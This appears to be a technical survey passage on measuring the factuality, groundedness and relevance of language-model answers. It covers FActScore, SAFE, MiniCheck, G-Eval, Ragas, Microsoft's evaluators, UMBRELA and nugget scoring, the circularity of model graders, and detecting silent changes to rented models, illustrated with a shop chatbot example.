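In their human study, Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Software split each biography into claims, annotators corrected the splits, and other annotators checked the claims against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims in a biography by InstructGPT, 58.3% by ChatGPT and 71.5% by PerplexityAI, which searches the web. Two annotators checked the same claims on a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of them. Biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system, and each cost about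 $4 to check.

To avoid this cost, Min and colleagues had a language model split each biography and another judge whether each claim was true. These are some of the resulting scores:

| Who or what checks the claims | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT without Wikipedia | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
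| Llama with Wikipedia passages and a word-probability test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |

Access to the source matters. Min and colleagues report an error below 2 percentage points, but no single checker achieved this for all three systems. Llama's estimates were within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but nearly 10 points too low for PerplexityAI. When given source passages, both checkers ranked the three systems correctly.

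A checker can also have a small error in its average score and still misjudge many single claims. If it wrongly passes 10 claims out of 100 and wrongly fails 10 others, its score is exactly right although it misjudged a fifth of the claims. ChatGPT was better than Llama on individual claims, but most of its mistakes were passing claims that it should have failed, so they did not fully cancel out. An application developer who wants to block bad answers needs a checker that is right about single claims, whereas a developer who only wants to compare two systems can tolerate errors that cancel out.

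### SAFE and MiniCheck

Wikipedia covers few of the subjects that people ask chatbots about. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, uses web search instead. It splits an answer into individual facts and checks them against the search results, so it can use more recent information than a fixed collection contains. According to *HalluLens* (2025), the original version used GPT-3.5 as its language model and Google as its search engine.

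*FactAlign* (2024) replaced the Google search with a cheaper search of Wikipedia. This version's counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93 with the original's, but the correlation was 0.82 for unsupported claims, which are the ones a developer wants to find. These figures compare two versions of the same checker, so they don't show whether either version agrees with people.

*MiniCheck* (2024) made checking cheaper by training a small model for it. The largest version learned from about 35,000 examples, of which 21,000 came from an existing entailment dataset and 14,000 were created with GPT-4's help. For some of the new examples, GPT-4 took each fact in a claim, wrote two sentences that support it only in combination, and then wrote a document containing both. The fact that customers have 14 days to return headphones might become "Audio products have a 14-day return period" and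 "Headphones count as audio products". A second document left out one of the two sentences, so it didn't support the claim. These pairs of documents trained the model to combine sentences and to detect when one was missing.

The largest MiniCheck model has 770 million parameters. Its balanced accuracy on ten human-labelled datasets was 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Testing all of the roughly 13,000 items cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. Results varied widely between datasets. MiniCheck scored 85.2% on long answers to general questions but only 59.0% on answers to questions written by experts, where GPT-4 scored 59.2% and no other model exceeded 60%. The average is therefore not a reliable guide for developers of medical or legal chatbots.

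*MiniCheck* also tested whether it was worth splitting sentences into claims. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points, lowered that of the largest MiniCheck model by 1.4 points, and multiplied the cost by two to four. However, it shows which part of a sentence is wrong, and it may help to find evidence for each part.

### The score depends on how the software cuts the claims

In the headphones example, the software could just as well have kept "The headphones come in black and white" as one claim. The supported share of the same reply would then be 2/3, or 0.67, instead of 0.75.

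Researchers have not settled how small a claim should be. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines it as an indivisible minimal fact but calls the definition a "contentious issue". *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that FActScore changes with the splitting method and that a higher score does not indicate better splitting. With one method, the original sentences supported only 86% of the extracted claims. *FIZZ* (2024) attributes such errors to the language model that does the splitting, which often adds facts from its own training. Like *A Closer Look*, *FIZZ* recommends removing any claim that the original text does not support, and it uses an entailment model to do so.

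Newer splitters seldom make this mistake. The method in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) produced claims that followed from the text 99% of the time. It also identifies sentences too ambiguous to interpret. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted. Only one misstated the answer, though another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

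The best size of claim remains an open question. According to the research reviewed in *CREDENCE* (2026), it depends on the checker. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) therefore trained a splitter to suit its checker. The resulting system had a macro-F1 of 71.8% across six test settings, two points higher than VeriScore, another claim-based method, although both produced about eight claims per answer. Its balanced accuracy was 71.4%, so it still made many mistakes.

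*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) helps explain why results differ so much between studies. Splitting a claim into parts improved the verdicts when each part had its own evidence and reliable labels, but made no difference or made them worse when the evidence was looser or the labels were noisy. For a chatbot that gives short answers from a single page, checking whole sentences is a reasonable starting point.

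### A short answer scores well by saying little

If the chatbot replies only "The headphones come in black", its supported share is 1, higher than for the longer reply. This is because FActScore measures precision but not recall. Min and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how often a model declines to answer and how many claims it makes. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores in their study, but GPT-4's biographies averaged 61 claims and ChatGPT's averaged 37.

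F1@K, introduced with SAFE, is the harmonic mean of precision and a form of recall. The developer chooses K, the number of supported claims that readers would want, and recall is the number of supported claims in the answer divided by K, capped at 1. With K = 3, the one-claim reply has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1@3 is 0.50. The four-claim reply has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1, so its F1@3 is 0.86. F1@K rewards a longer answer but doesn't check whether it includes the claim that matters. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that leaves out how she became queen.

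Obvious or repeated claims can also raise the score. Adding "The headphones have a colour" and "The shop sells headphones" to the four-claim reply would raise the supported share to 5/6, or 0.83. *Core* (2024) proposes counting only claims that are informative and unique. When *DnDScore* (2024) applied this filter, FActScore changed by less than two points for most splitting methods and by almost four for one. Padding thus seems a small problem in ordinary answers, but it could become a larger one if a developer trains a model to raise this score.

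### True claims can mislead together

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked models for biographies of people who share their name with someone else. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer, and the year of death is that of a man in American football. No such person existed, but the biography's FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim in it.

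To fix this, D-FActScore first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then picks the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the whole group against that page alone. Scores fell by 8% to 16% for the models that mixed people up. A shop that sells two headphones with similar names could use the same method, checking each group of claims against a single product page.

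Citation recall measures whether the documents an answer cites fully support its text. Chiang and Lee point out that it has the same flaw, because each half of a false biography can cite a genuine page. The presence of an unchecked citation is even weaker evidence that a sentence is supported. In the study by Min and colleagues, 36.0% of PerplexityAI's supported sentences had a citation, as did 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

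A text can also mislead by changing the order of events. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had a language model retell summaries of books and television episodes with the events in a different order, which changed what seemed to cause what. FActScore did no better than guessing at telling the true versions from the false ones, with an AUC of 0.50. GPT-4o mini did best, with 0.64, when it judged the whole text at once. Zheng and colleagues tested no larger commercial model, so current ones may do better. Their own method, DoveScore, also checks the order of events and did over 8% better than the other claim-based methods, but it still makes many errors.

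A statement can mislead even when nothing in it has been rearranged. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that checkers should also consider what readers will infer. If a text mentions a couple's fight and then their separation, readers will assume the fight caused the separation, even if one partner had already decided to leave. Rashkin and colleagues had their raters judge whole summaries for this reason. FACTS Grounding, a later benchmark, also judges the whole answer. A developer can check individual claims to locate errors and also judge the whole answer to catch false impressions.

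### A wrong source produces a grounded falsehood

The claim about the 14-day limit passes because it matches the page, which is out of date. This is the problem described in the first section. *TRUE* likewise counts any text that matches its source as consistent, even if the source is wrong. Rashkin and colleagues recommend measuring the source's quality separately.

Searching the web, as SAFE does, helps if the search finds a better source than the one the model used. But it may find the same outdated page, and it can't find a policy the shop has never published. For claims about prices, deadlines and rights, the shop can instead check against its current terms of sale. The 14-day claim then fails, and the score of the four-claim reply drops from 0.75 to 0.50, which is the share of its claims that are true.

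## Language models that grade grounding and relevance, 2023 to 2026

Most of the checkers in the previous section do one job, such as testing whether one text implies another, and many needed training for it. From 2023 on, developers increasingly used general-purpose language models with written instructions instead. A developer can switch from measuring groundedness to measuring relevance by changing only the instructions.

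### How a grader works

Suppose the shop wants a grader to check whether its chatbot's answers are grounded. The instructions include a criterion, such as that every claim in the answer must follow from the page, and a scale, such as pass or fail, 1 to 5, or 0 to 100. Preferably, they also describe what each score means. Software adds the page and the answer to these instructions and sends everything to the grader.

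Many developers also ask the grader to reason before it gives a score, for instance by listing the claims and looking for each one on the page. A model writes one token at a time, so the reasoning can affect the score only if it comes first. The instructions also specify a format for the result, such as a last line that begins with "Score:", so that the software can find the number.

A grader that is given only the page and the answer can't detect that the 14-day limit is out of date. Graders also generate text partly at random, so the same answer may get a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. Microsoft therefore advises developers to set a target range for these scores instead of a single value.

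### G-Eval and the probability-weighted score

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced a grader that many later ones resemble. The developer describes the task and defines a criterion, such as a summary's coherence, scored from 1 to 5. The language model uses this description to write its own evaluation steps: read the article, compare the summary with it, and assign a score. The software adds these steps to the instructions, followed by an article, a summary and a form with a blank for the score.

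When they simply read off the number, Liu and colleagues ran into two problems. On some tasks the grader gave nearly everything the same score, often a 3. It also kept to whole numbers even when the instructions asked for decimals, so many summaries tied. G-Eval therefore uses the probability p that the model assigns to each possible score s:

score = Σᵢ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

Suppose a 3 is the most likely score for each of two answers. For the first, the probabilities are 0.3 for a 2, 0.6 for a 3 and 0.1 for a 4, which gives a weighted score of 2.8. For the second, they are 0.6 for a 3 and 0.4 for a 4, which gives 3.4. The answers would tie on whole-number scores, but the weighted scores show that the grader rates the second higher.

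This requires access to the probabilities, which GPT-4 did not offer at the time, so Liu and colleagues had it score every text 20 times and averaged the results. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of models that give harmful answers, still uses the weighted score, on a scale from 0 to 100. In its example, a 60% probability of a score of 30 and a 40% probability of a score of 40 give a weighted score of 34.

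Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on the *SummEval* ratings from the section on reference scores, this time summary by summary. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. UniEval in this table is a smaller model that its developers trained to evaluate texts:

| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
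| ROUGE-1 | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.326 | 0.192 |
| BERTScore | 0.284 | 0.110 | 0.193 | 0.312 | 0.225 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 |

Most of the improvement came from the stronger model. With GPT-4, the average correlation fell only from 0.514 to 0.502 without the probabilities and to 0.500 without the evaluation steps. The probabilities mattered more for GPT-3.5, whose average fell from 0.401 to 0.346 without them.

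G-Eval's advantage over older scores was largest on summaries that reworded the source. On one-sentence BBC summaries like those Maynez and colleagues studied, ROUGE-L and BERTScore had almost no correlation with human judgments of consistency (−0.01 and 0.01), while G-Eval with GPT-4 reached 0.54. Even at 0.54, people and the grader would rank many individual summaries differently.

### Ragas

G-Eval has a language model give one overall score, whereas *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) breaks the judgment into smaller tasks and computes the score from the results. Its three measures need no reference answer, so they suit developers who have documents and questions but no approved answers.

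The shop's page from the earlier example reads, "Customers may return headphones within 14 days. The headphones come in black, white and blue." A customer asks, "How long is the return period for headphones?" and the chatbot replies, "You have 14 days to return the headphones. They come in black and white, and we pay the return postage."

Faithfulness, the Ragas name for groundedness, is the supported share from the previous section. With S for the statements in the answer and V for those that the context supports:

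F = |V| / |S|

As before, the page supports three of the reply's four claims, so F is 0.75.

Answer relevance works backwards. A language model sees only the answer and writes n questions that it could be answering. An embedding model turns these questions and the customer's real question q into vectors, and the score is the average cosine similarity:

AR = (1/n) × Σᵢ cos(q, qᵢ)

For the reply above, the model might write these questions:

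| Generated question | Cosine with the real question (invented for this example) |
|---|---|
| How long do customers have to return the headphones? | 0.95 |
| What are the colours and return terms of the headphones? | 0.85 |
| Who pays the postage when a customer returns headphones? | 0.75 |

The average is 0.85. For the shorter answer "You have 14 days to return the headphones", all three questions would probably resemble the top one, and the score would be about 0.95. The remarks about colours and postage, which the customer did not ask for, therefore lower the score. But "You have 30 days to return the headphones" would lead to the same questions and the same score, because Es and colleagues deliberately left factual correctness out of this measure. The method is also unreliable for very short answers, because a model given only "14 days" could just as easily generate the question "How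 long is a fortnight?"

Context relevance is about the search and not the answer. A language model copies out the sentences of the context that could help answer the question, and the score is their share:

CR = extracted sentences / all sentences in the context

Only one of the page's two sentences is about returns, so CR is 1/2, or 0.50. If that sentence were on a page of ten sentences, CR would be 0.10, although the customer could get the same answer. Es and colleagues penalise surplus text because long contexts cost more to process and models use them less well. CR does not detect missing information, so it stays at 0.50 even if the shop does not take back opened headphones and the search misses the page with that rule.

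Es and colleagues tested the measures on WikiEval, a dataset they built from 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. ChatGPT wrote a question about each page and answered it. Each question also had a worse version of the answer or of the context, and Es and colleagues checked whether Ragas gave a higher score to the version that two human annotators preferred. The annotators agreed with each other in about 95% of cases on faithfulness and context relevance and in about 90% on answer relevance.

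| Property | What the worse version was | Ragas | Score from 0 to 10 | Direct choice between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | An answer that ChatGPT wrote without seeing the page | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Answer relevance | A deliberately incomplete answer | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Context relevance | The context with less relevant sentences added | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last two columns show ChatGPT's results when it judged the versions directly, without the Ragas steps. Guessing would give 0.50, so asking it to pick the better version was practically useless. Splitting the answer into claims greatly improved the results for faithfulness, at least with the GPT-3.5 model of the time.

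The 0.95 probably overstates how well the method would work in practice. The events happened after the model's training data ended, so an answer written without the page would often contain obvious inventions. A developer is more likely to be looking for one wrong detail in an otherwise faithful answer, which is harder to detect. With about 50 pairs per property, chance alone could also shift the figures for answer and context relevance by about 12 points in either direction.

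A developer can also train a grader instead of prompting one, as in the ARES framework. According to *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025), ARES showed that a small amount of training data is enough to turn an open-source model into an effective grader. The developer can run this grader in-house and keep it unchanged, but has to prepare the training data first.

### Microsoft's evaluators

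Microsoft sells graders of this kind ready-made as part of Foundry. These are the ones for RAG systems:

| Evaluator | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Answer and context; question optional | 1 to 5 |
| Groundedness Pro (preview) | Question, answer and context | Pass or fail |
| Relevance | Question and answer | 1 to 5 |
| Retrieval | Question and context | 1 to 5 |
| Response Completeness (preview) | Answer and reference answer | 1 to 5 |
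| Document Retrieval | Retrieved documents and relevance labels | Several search measures |

Every evaluator with a 1-to-5 scale has a default pass mark of 3, which the developer can change. The grader also gives a reason for its score. The developer supplies the grading language model, except for Groundedness Pro, which runs on Microsoft's own content safety service. According to the Chinese edition of Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators*, supplying the question makes the Groundedness score more accurate. Microsoft does not recommend the preview versions for live products.

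Microsoft compares groundedness to precision and completeness to recall to explain what each evaluator looks for, but a groundedness score of 4 out of 5 doesn't mean that the context supports 80% of the claims. In Microsoft's example of a completeness score of 1, the reference answer is that a shareholder meeting discussed the chief executive's pay, but the graded answer mentions operational efficiency and financing instead. An answer that covered half of the expected points could get a 2, a 3 or a 4, depending on how the grader interprets its instructions. A developer who wants the proportion of claims supported or points covered would need to count them.

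Two tools can also score the same property differently. Microsoft's example for the Retrieval evaluator asks where Marie Curie was born and supplies three sentences of context. The first names Warsaw, and the others give her date of birth and describe her as a French scientist. The evaluator gives this context a 5, partly because the useful sentence comes first. Ragas would probably give it 0.33, since only one of the three sentences is needed. Neither result is wrong, because Microsoft's evaluator gives higher scores when the right passage is at the top, while Ragas lowers the score for unneeded sentences.

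In *The Future of AI*, a post on Microsoft's blog, Liu (2025) calls retrieval, groundedness and relevance the "RAG triad" and recommends using groundedness and relevance to tune a system. A team grades the answers produced under different search settings and keeps the settings that score best. For teams that can label documents, Liu also recommends tuning the search with the Document Retrieval evaluator. Its measures come from research on search engines, where people have labelled documents for relevance for decades.

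### Graded relevance in search research

The main setting for this research is the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. Teams run their search systems on the same questions, and trained assessors, such as retired intelligence analysts, grade the results from 0 to 3. A passage gets 0 if it has nothing to do with the question, 1 if it is on the subject but doesn't answer the question, 2 if its answer is unclear or surrounded by other material, and 3 if it is devoted to the question and answers it.

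The usual measure of a ranking is nDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain. It adds up the grades but gives less weight to passages further down the list, then divides by the total for the best possible order. In a common version, with i as the position in the list:

DCG = Σᵢ gradeᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG / DCG of the best order

Suppose a search for the return period of headphones ranks a page that mentions returns but no deadline first (grade 1), the right page second (grade 3) and the opening hours third (grade 0). DCG is 1/1 + 3/1.58 + 0, or 2.89. Swapping the first two pages would give the highest possible DCG, 3.63, so nDCG is 2.89/3.63, or 0.80.

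Labelling by people is slow, and a language model can do it instead. Microsoft's search engine Bing has used language models alongside human labellers since late 2022, but Microsoft did not release its software. In *UMBRELA*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) reproduced the method with GPT-4o and published the tool. The tool gives the model the same four grades and instructs it to consider what the searcher probably wants, how well the passage matches this and how trustworthy the passage is. The model then gives a grade without an explanation.

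On single passages, UMBRELA's labels agreed only fairly with those of NIST's assessors from 2019 to 2023, with a kappa of 0.31 to 0.37 for the four grades. Merging the grades into relevant (2 and 3) and not relevant (0 and 1) raised kappa to between 0.42 and 0.50. UMBRELA gave the same grade to about 75% of the passages that the assessors graded 0, but to only about 30% of those they graded 2. Ranking the search systems by nDCG still produced similar orders with either set of labels, with a Kendall's tau between 0.87 and 0.94, because the errors on single passages largely cancelled out over a whole test.

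Some of the disagreements were due to assessors' mistakes. For the question "what is the daily life of thai people", an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about the colours of the Thai flag. UMBRELA gave it a 0, and Upadhyay and colleagues agreed with the lower grade.

A larger test followed at TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, with new questions from Bing's logs. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, analysed 77 sets of search results from 19 teams. They ranked the systems by UMBRELA's labels and by the assessors' labels. On the 27 questions that assessors labelled entirely by hand, tau between the two rankings was 0.89. When they ranked the systems on each question separately, tau averaged only 0.55. Showing the assessors UMBRELA's labels, or using UMBRELA to discard irrelevant passages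 beforehand, did not noticeably improve the rankings.

The assessors were stricter than UMBRELA. They agreed with 263 of its top grades but lowered another 384 to a 2. One passage described a Roman commander in a series of clues without naming him. UMBRELA correctly identified him as Marius and gave the passage a 3, while the assessor gave it a 0. The study did not have two people label the same questions, so it can't show whether UMBRELA differed from the assessors more than they would have differed from one another.

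UMBRELA's instruction to consider trustworthiness wouldn't help with the shop's outdated page unless something on the page indicated how old it was. The page is devoted to the headphones question and appears to answer it, so both UMBRELA and a careful assessor would give it a 3.

### Nuggets of required information

Graded labels show whether a search found good passages, but a RAG system also has to put their content into an answer. To measure this, TREC revived a method from 2003 based on nuggets, which are facts that belong in a good answer. Assessors list nuggets from the relevant documents and mark each one "vital" if a good answer must contain it or "okay" if it is merely useful. They then check which nuggets appear in each system's answer, regardless of wording.

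Pradeep and colleagues automated both steps with GPT-4o. The model reads the relevant passages in turn and revises a list of up to 30 nuggets. It then labels each nugget vital or okay, and the software keeps the 20 most important ones. For each answer, the model decides whether it supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score, V, counts only full support for vital nuggets, while A counts full support for all nuggets:

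V = vital nuggets fully supported / all vital nuggets

A = nuggets fully supported / all nuggets

Suppose a customer asks how to return headphones and the chatbot replies "You can return them within 30 days at any of our shops."

| Nugget | Importance | Does the reply contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers have 30 days to return headphones | Vital | Yes |
| Customers need to bring the receipt | Vital | No |
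| Customers can return them in a shop or by post | Okay | Partly |

V is 1/2 and A is 1/3. Both are forms of recall, so an invented claim in the reply would lower its FActScore but not V or A. The nuggets also come from documents, so an outdated page could put "14 days" on the list, and the correct reply would lose a point.

The fully automatic method ranked the systems much as people did. Kendall's tau for V was 0.887 against a version in which assessors edited GPT-4o's list of nuggets and checked the answers themselves. It was 0.727 against nuggets that assessors wrote from scratch, a drop partly due to having 20 questions instead of 36. When tau was calculated for each question and then averaged, it was between 0.36 and 0.54, and Pradeep and colleagues consider the method inadequate for finding faults in individual answers.

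When people edited the nuggets and GPT-4o only checked the answers against them, the average tau for single questions rose from 0.49 to 0.66. Editing a list of nuggets took an assessor about an hour per question, compared with two and a half hours to write one from scratch. The list is reusable, so a developer testing many versions of a chatbot can have it edited once and leave the repeated checking to a grader.

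GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors when checking nuggets. On the same edited nuggets, the assessors found full support in 35.6% of cases and partial support in 6.6%, while GPT-4o found full support in 27.2% and partial support in 18.7%. UMBRELA, which also runs on GPT-4o, was more lenient than the assessors. The same model may therefore be lenient on one task and strict on another, so developers should check a grader against people on the task they want it for.

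### The circularity objection

A team that follows Liu's advice keeps the settings that the grader scores highest. Some of those settings may score well only because of the grader's mistakes, so its final score for the system may be too high. The problem is worse if the system itself uses a similar model, for instance to choose passages. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, call this circularity. In the extreme case, a system that ranks passages with the grader itself would get a perfect score.

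In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), Soboroff of NIST argues that any set of labels treats the labeller's opinion as perfect, so a system that is better than the labeller loses points wherever the two differ. If the labeller is one of the best available models, the test can't show that another system is better. Soboroff concedes that human labels have limits too, since another person with the same question would judge differently, but argues that a person's opinion has an authority that a model's lacks, because search systems exist to serve people.

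Some direct evidence suggests that graders favour text like their own. When Liu and colleagues compared freelance writers' summaries with GPT-3.5's, G-Eval gave GPT-3.5's higher average scores even when people preferred the freelancer's. They warn that this evidence is preliminary, partly because people hardly agreed on which summaries were better.

Defenders of automatic labels reply that the labels produce the right ranking of systems. Upadhyay and colleagues, including Soboroff, conclude from the tau of 0.89 that UMBRELA's labels can replace manual ones for comparing whole systems.

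Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, re-examined the same data and disputed the conclusion. A high tau is easy to get when some systems are much worse than others, because any sensible measure ranks those last. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) makes the same point: using a larger and more varied set of systems can raise tau even if the grader can't tell the best ones apart. Among the best 60 systems, UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed about which system was better in about 8% of pairs. Among the best 20, they disagreed in 24% of pairs, and tau was 0.51.

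Clarke and Dietz also report on a system that one team built to exploit automatic labels. It collected results from 15 searches and used GPT-4o to rank them. The system came 5th when scored with UMBRELA's labels and 28th when scored with the assessors' labels.

They then simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA to reorder its results. Judged by the assessors' labels, the systems got better, so a grader is a useful component. But it was no longer a good measure of the systems that contained it:

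| | Original systems | After reordering with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which UMBRELA and the assessors disagree, best 60 | 8% | 18% |
| Kendall's tau, best 60 | about 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Kendall's tau, best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Twelve of the reordered systems had an nDCG above 0.95, close to perfect, by UMBRELA's labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 by the assessors' labels. Among the top five systems, tau was −0.40 because UMBRELA put 7 of the 10 pairs in the opposite order from the assessors. With so few systems and only 27 questions, the exact figures for the top of the list are uncertain, but the inflation in scores is too large to be due to chance.

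Both sides have a point, depending on which systems are compared. A grader can tell a good search method from a poor one, but an application developer usually compares two versions of the same chatbot that differ in one setting. That is closer to comparing two of the top 20 systems than comparing a top system with a bottom one. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) advises against using a grader if the system being graded may include the same procedure or a closely related one. A developer who has tuned a chatbot with Groundedness and Relevance can still use those scores to catch obvious failures, but should have people label a fresh sample of answers before deciding that the new version is better.

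### What a reference answer adds

The objection is weaker if the grader has information that the system lacked, such as a reference answer. If the reference answer gives the correct period as 30 days, the grader can fail the answer "14 days" even if the same model wrote that answer.

In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reference helps a language model grade writing. Their test covers four types of writing task in English and Chinese, and most of the references are texts by professional writers. People with a background in writing rated outputs from nine models on 200 of the tasks. Feng and colleagues then checked how often their grader, GPT-5.2, agreed with these people on which of two outputs was better. Guessing would give about 50% agreement. They repeated the test without the reference, without the scoring rubric and without the "traits", another part of the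 grader's instructions.

| Task | Full instructions | Without the rubric | Without the traits | Without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill a gap in a text | 88% | 76% | 78% | 72% |
| Expand an outline | 88% | 78% | 82% | 64% |
| Revise a draft | 90% | 74% | 78% | 64% |
| Write a whole text from a short instruction | 92% | 72% | 76% | 56% |

On average, removing the reference lowered agreement by 25.5 points, compared with 14.5 for removing the rubric and 11 for removing the traits. Without a reference, the grader did only slightly better than guessing on the last task, although GPT-5.2 was among the strongest models available when Feng and colleagues ran the test.

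These are writing tasks, so the figures don't carry over directly to factual answers, but they suggest that a grader depends most on a reference when it has little else to compare the output with. The loss was smallest, at 16 points, for the task that comes with the surrounding text, and largest, at 36 points, for the one that comes with only a short instruction. A groundedness grader can compare the answer with the context. A relevance grader that sees only a question and an answer has less to compare, which is a bigger problem if its score is also supposed to cover accuracy, as with Microsoft's Relevance evaluator.

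## Measuring a model that someone else trains, 2023 to 2026

A test score describes the answers a system gave on the day of the test. An application developer wants the score to hold for next month's answers too, but the provider can change the model in the meantime.

### What the developer cannot see

A developer reaches a rented model through an endpoint, an internet address that receives text and returns the model's answer. The developer can't see most of the system behind it. Providers seldom publish their training data, so a developer can't look up whether it included the test questions. The provider can also add its own instructions to the developer's, change how long the model reasons by default, or move the model to different hardware.

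Token probabilities would help, because they reveal small changes that don't show in the text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23% of the 710 endpoints tested on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned probabilities. Without them, a developer can't compute G-Eval's weighted score directly.

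A model's name may not identify it, since a provider can point the same name at an updated version. Asking the model is also unreliable. In tests by Cai and colleagues, models named at most their family and maker. They correctly answered fewer than 5% of questions about their size or numerical precision, and asking was a much less accurate method when a hidden instruction told them to claim to be Llama.

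### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provides the best-known evidence of change. OpenAI offered dated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023, and the paper compares their answers to the same questions on eight tasks. In one task, the models had to reason step by step and then say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. In another, they had to write short programs and return only the code.

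| | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers: correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Programs that passed the tests as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Programs that passed after removal of other text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers fell as its replies got shorter. The replies averaged 638 characters in March, because the model wrote out its reasoning as instructed, but only 4 in June, enough for a yes or no. The programs failed because the June versions put formatting marks around the code, which stopped it from running.

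The first version of the study had used 500 numbers, all prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that such a test can't distinguish a model that recognises primes from one that always says "prime". They tried 500 numbers that were not prime and found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and "not prime" in June. The models listed possible divisors but didn't divide by them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that the study didn't show a loss of ability. They also criticised the code test for counting extra text as failure without checking whether the code was correct.

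The figures in the table come from a later version of the study, which added 500 non-primes and a test of the code without the extra text. The code results support the critics, since GPT-4's programs had improved. In the prime test, the June version called 98.7% of all numbers non-prime, so its 51.1% accuracy came from guessing. The March result of 84% is too high for pure guessing, but the added non-primes were easy. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from a range where more than half of the non-primes are even, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30.

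A change in a model's behaviour can harm an application as much as a loss of ability, as Narayanan and Kapoor also point out. A product that ran GPT-4's code directly would have failed far more often in June, even though the code was better.

### Changes under an unchanged name

Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled, but a developer is worse off when a model changes and its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025, both under that name, which counted helpful and harmful behaviour in long conversations. Harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour in August, and the ratio was roughly reversed in October. Different teams ran the two tests, but ChatGPT-4o got similar results in both, so the test procedure probably doesn't explain the reversal.

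Continuous monitoring gives a better idea of how common such changes are. For more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first token of each reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Thirty-four of these affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and many companies serve. Two of the companies replied to questions about suspected changes, but both declined to give details.

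*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for detecting changes to a model from the text of its replies alone. The method looks for short prompts after which two tokens are almost equally likely to come next. A tiny change to the model is then enough to make one of the two tokens stop appearing. The software collects 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a baseline and later compares a few new replies with them. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed and stayed changed. The endpoints were mostly inexpensive ones, so this rate may not apply to the leading commercial models. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

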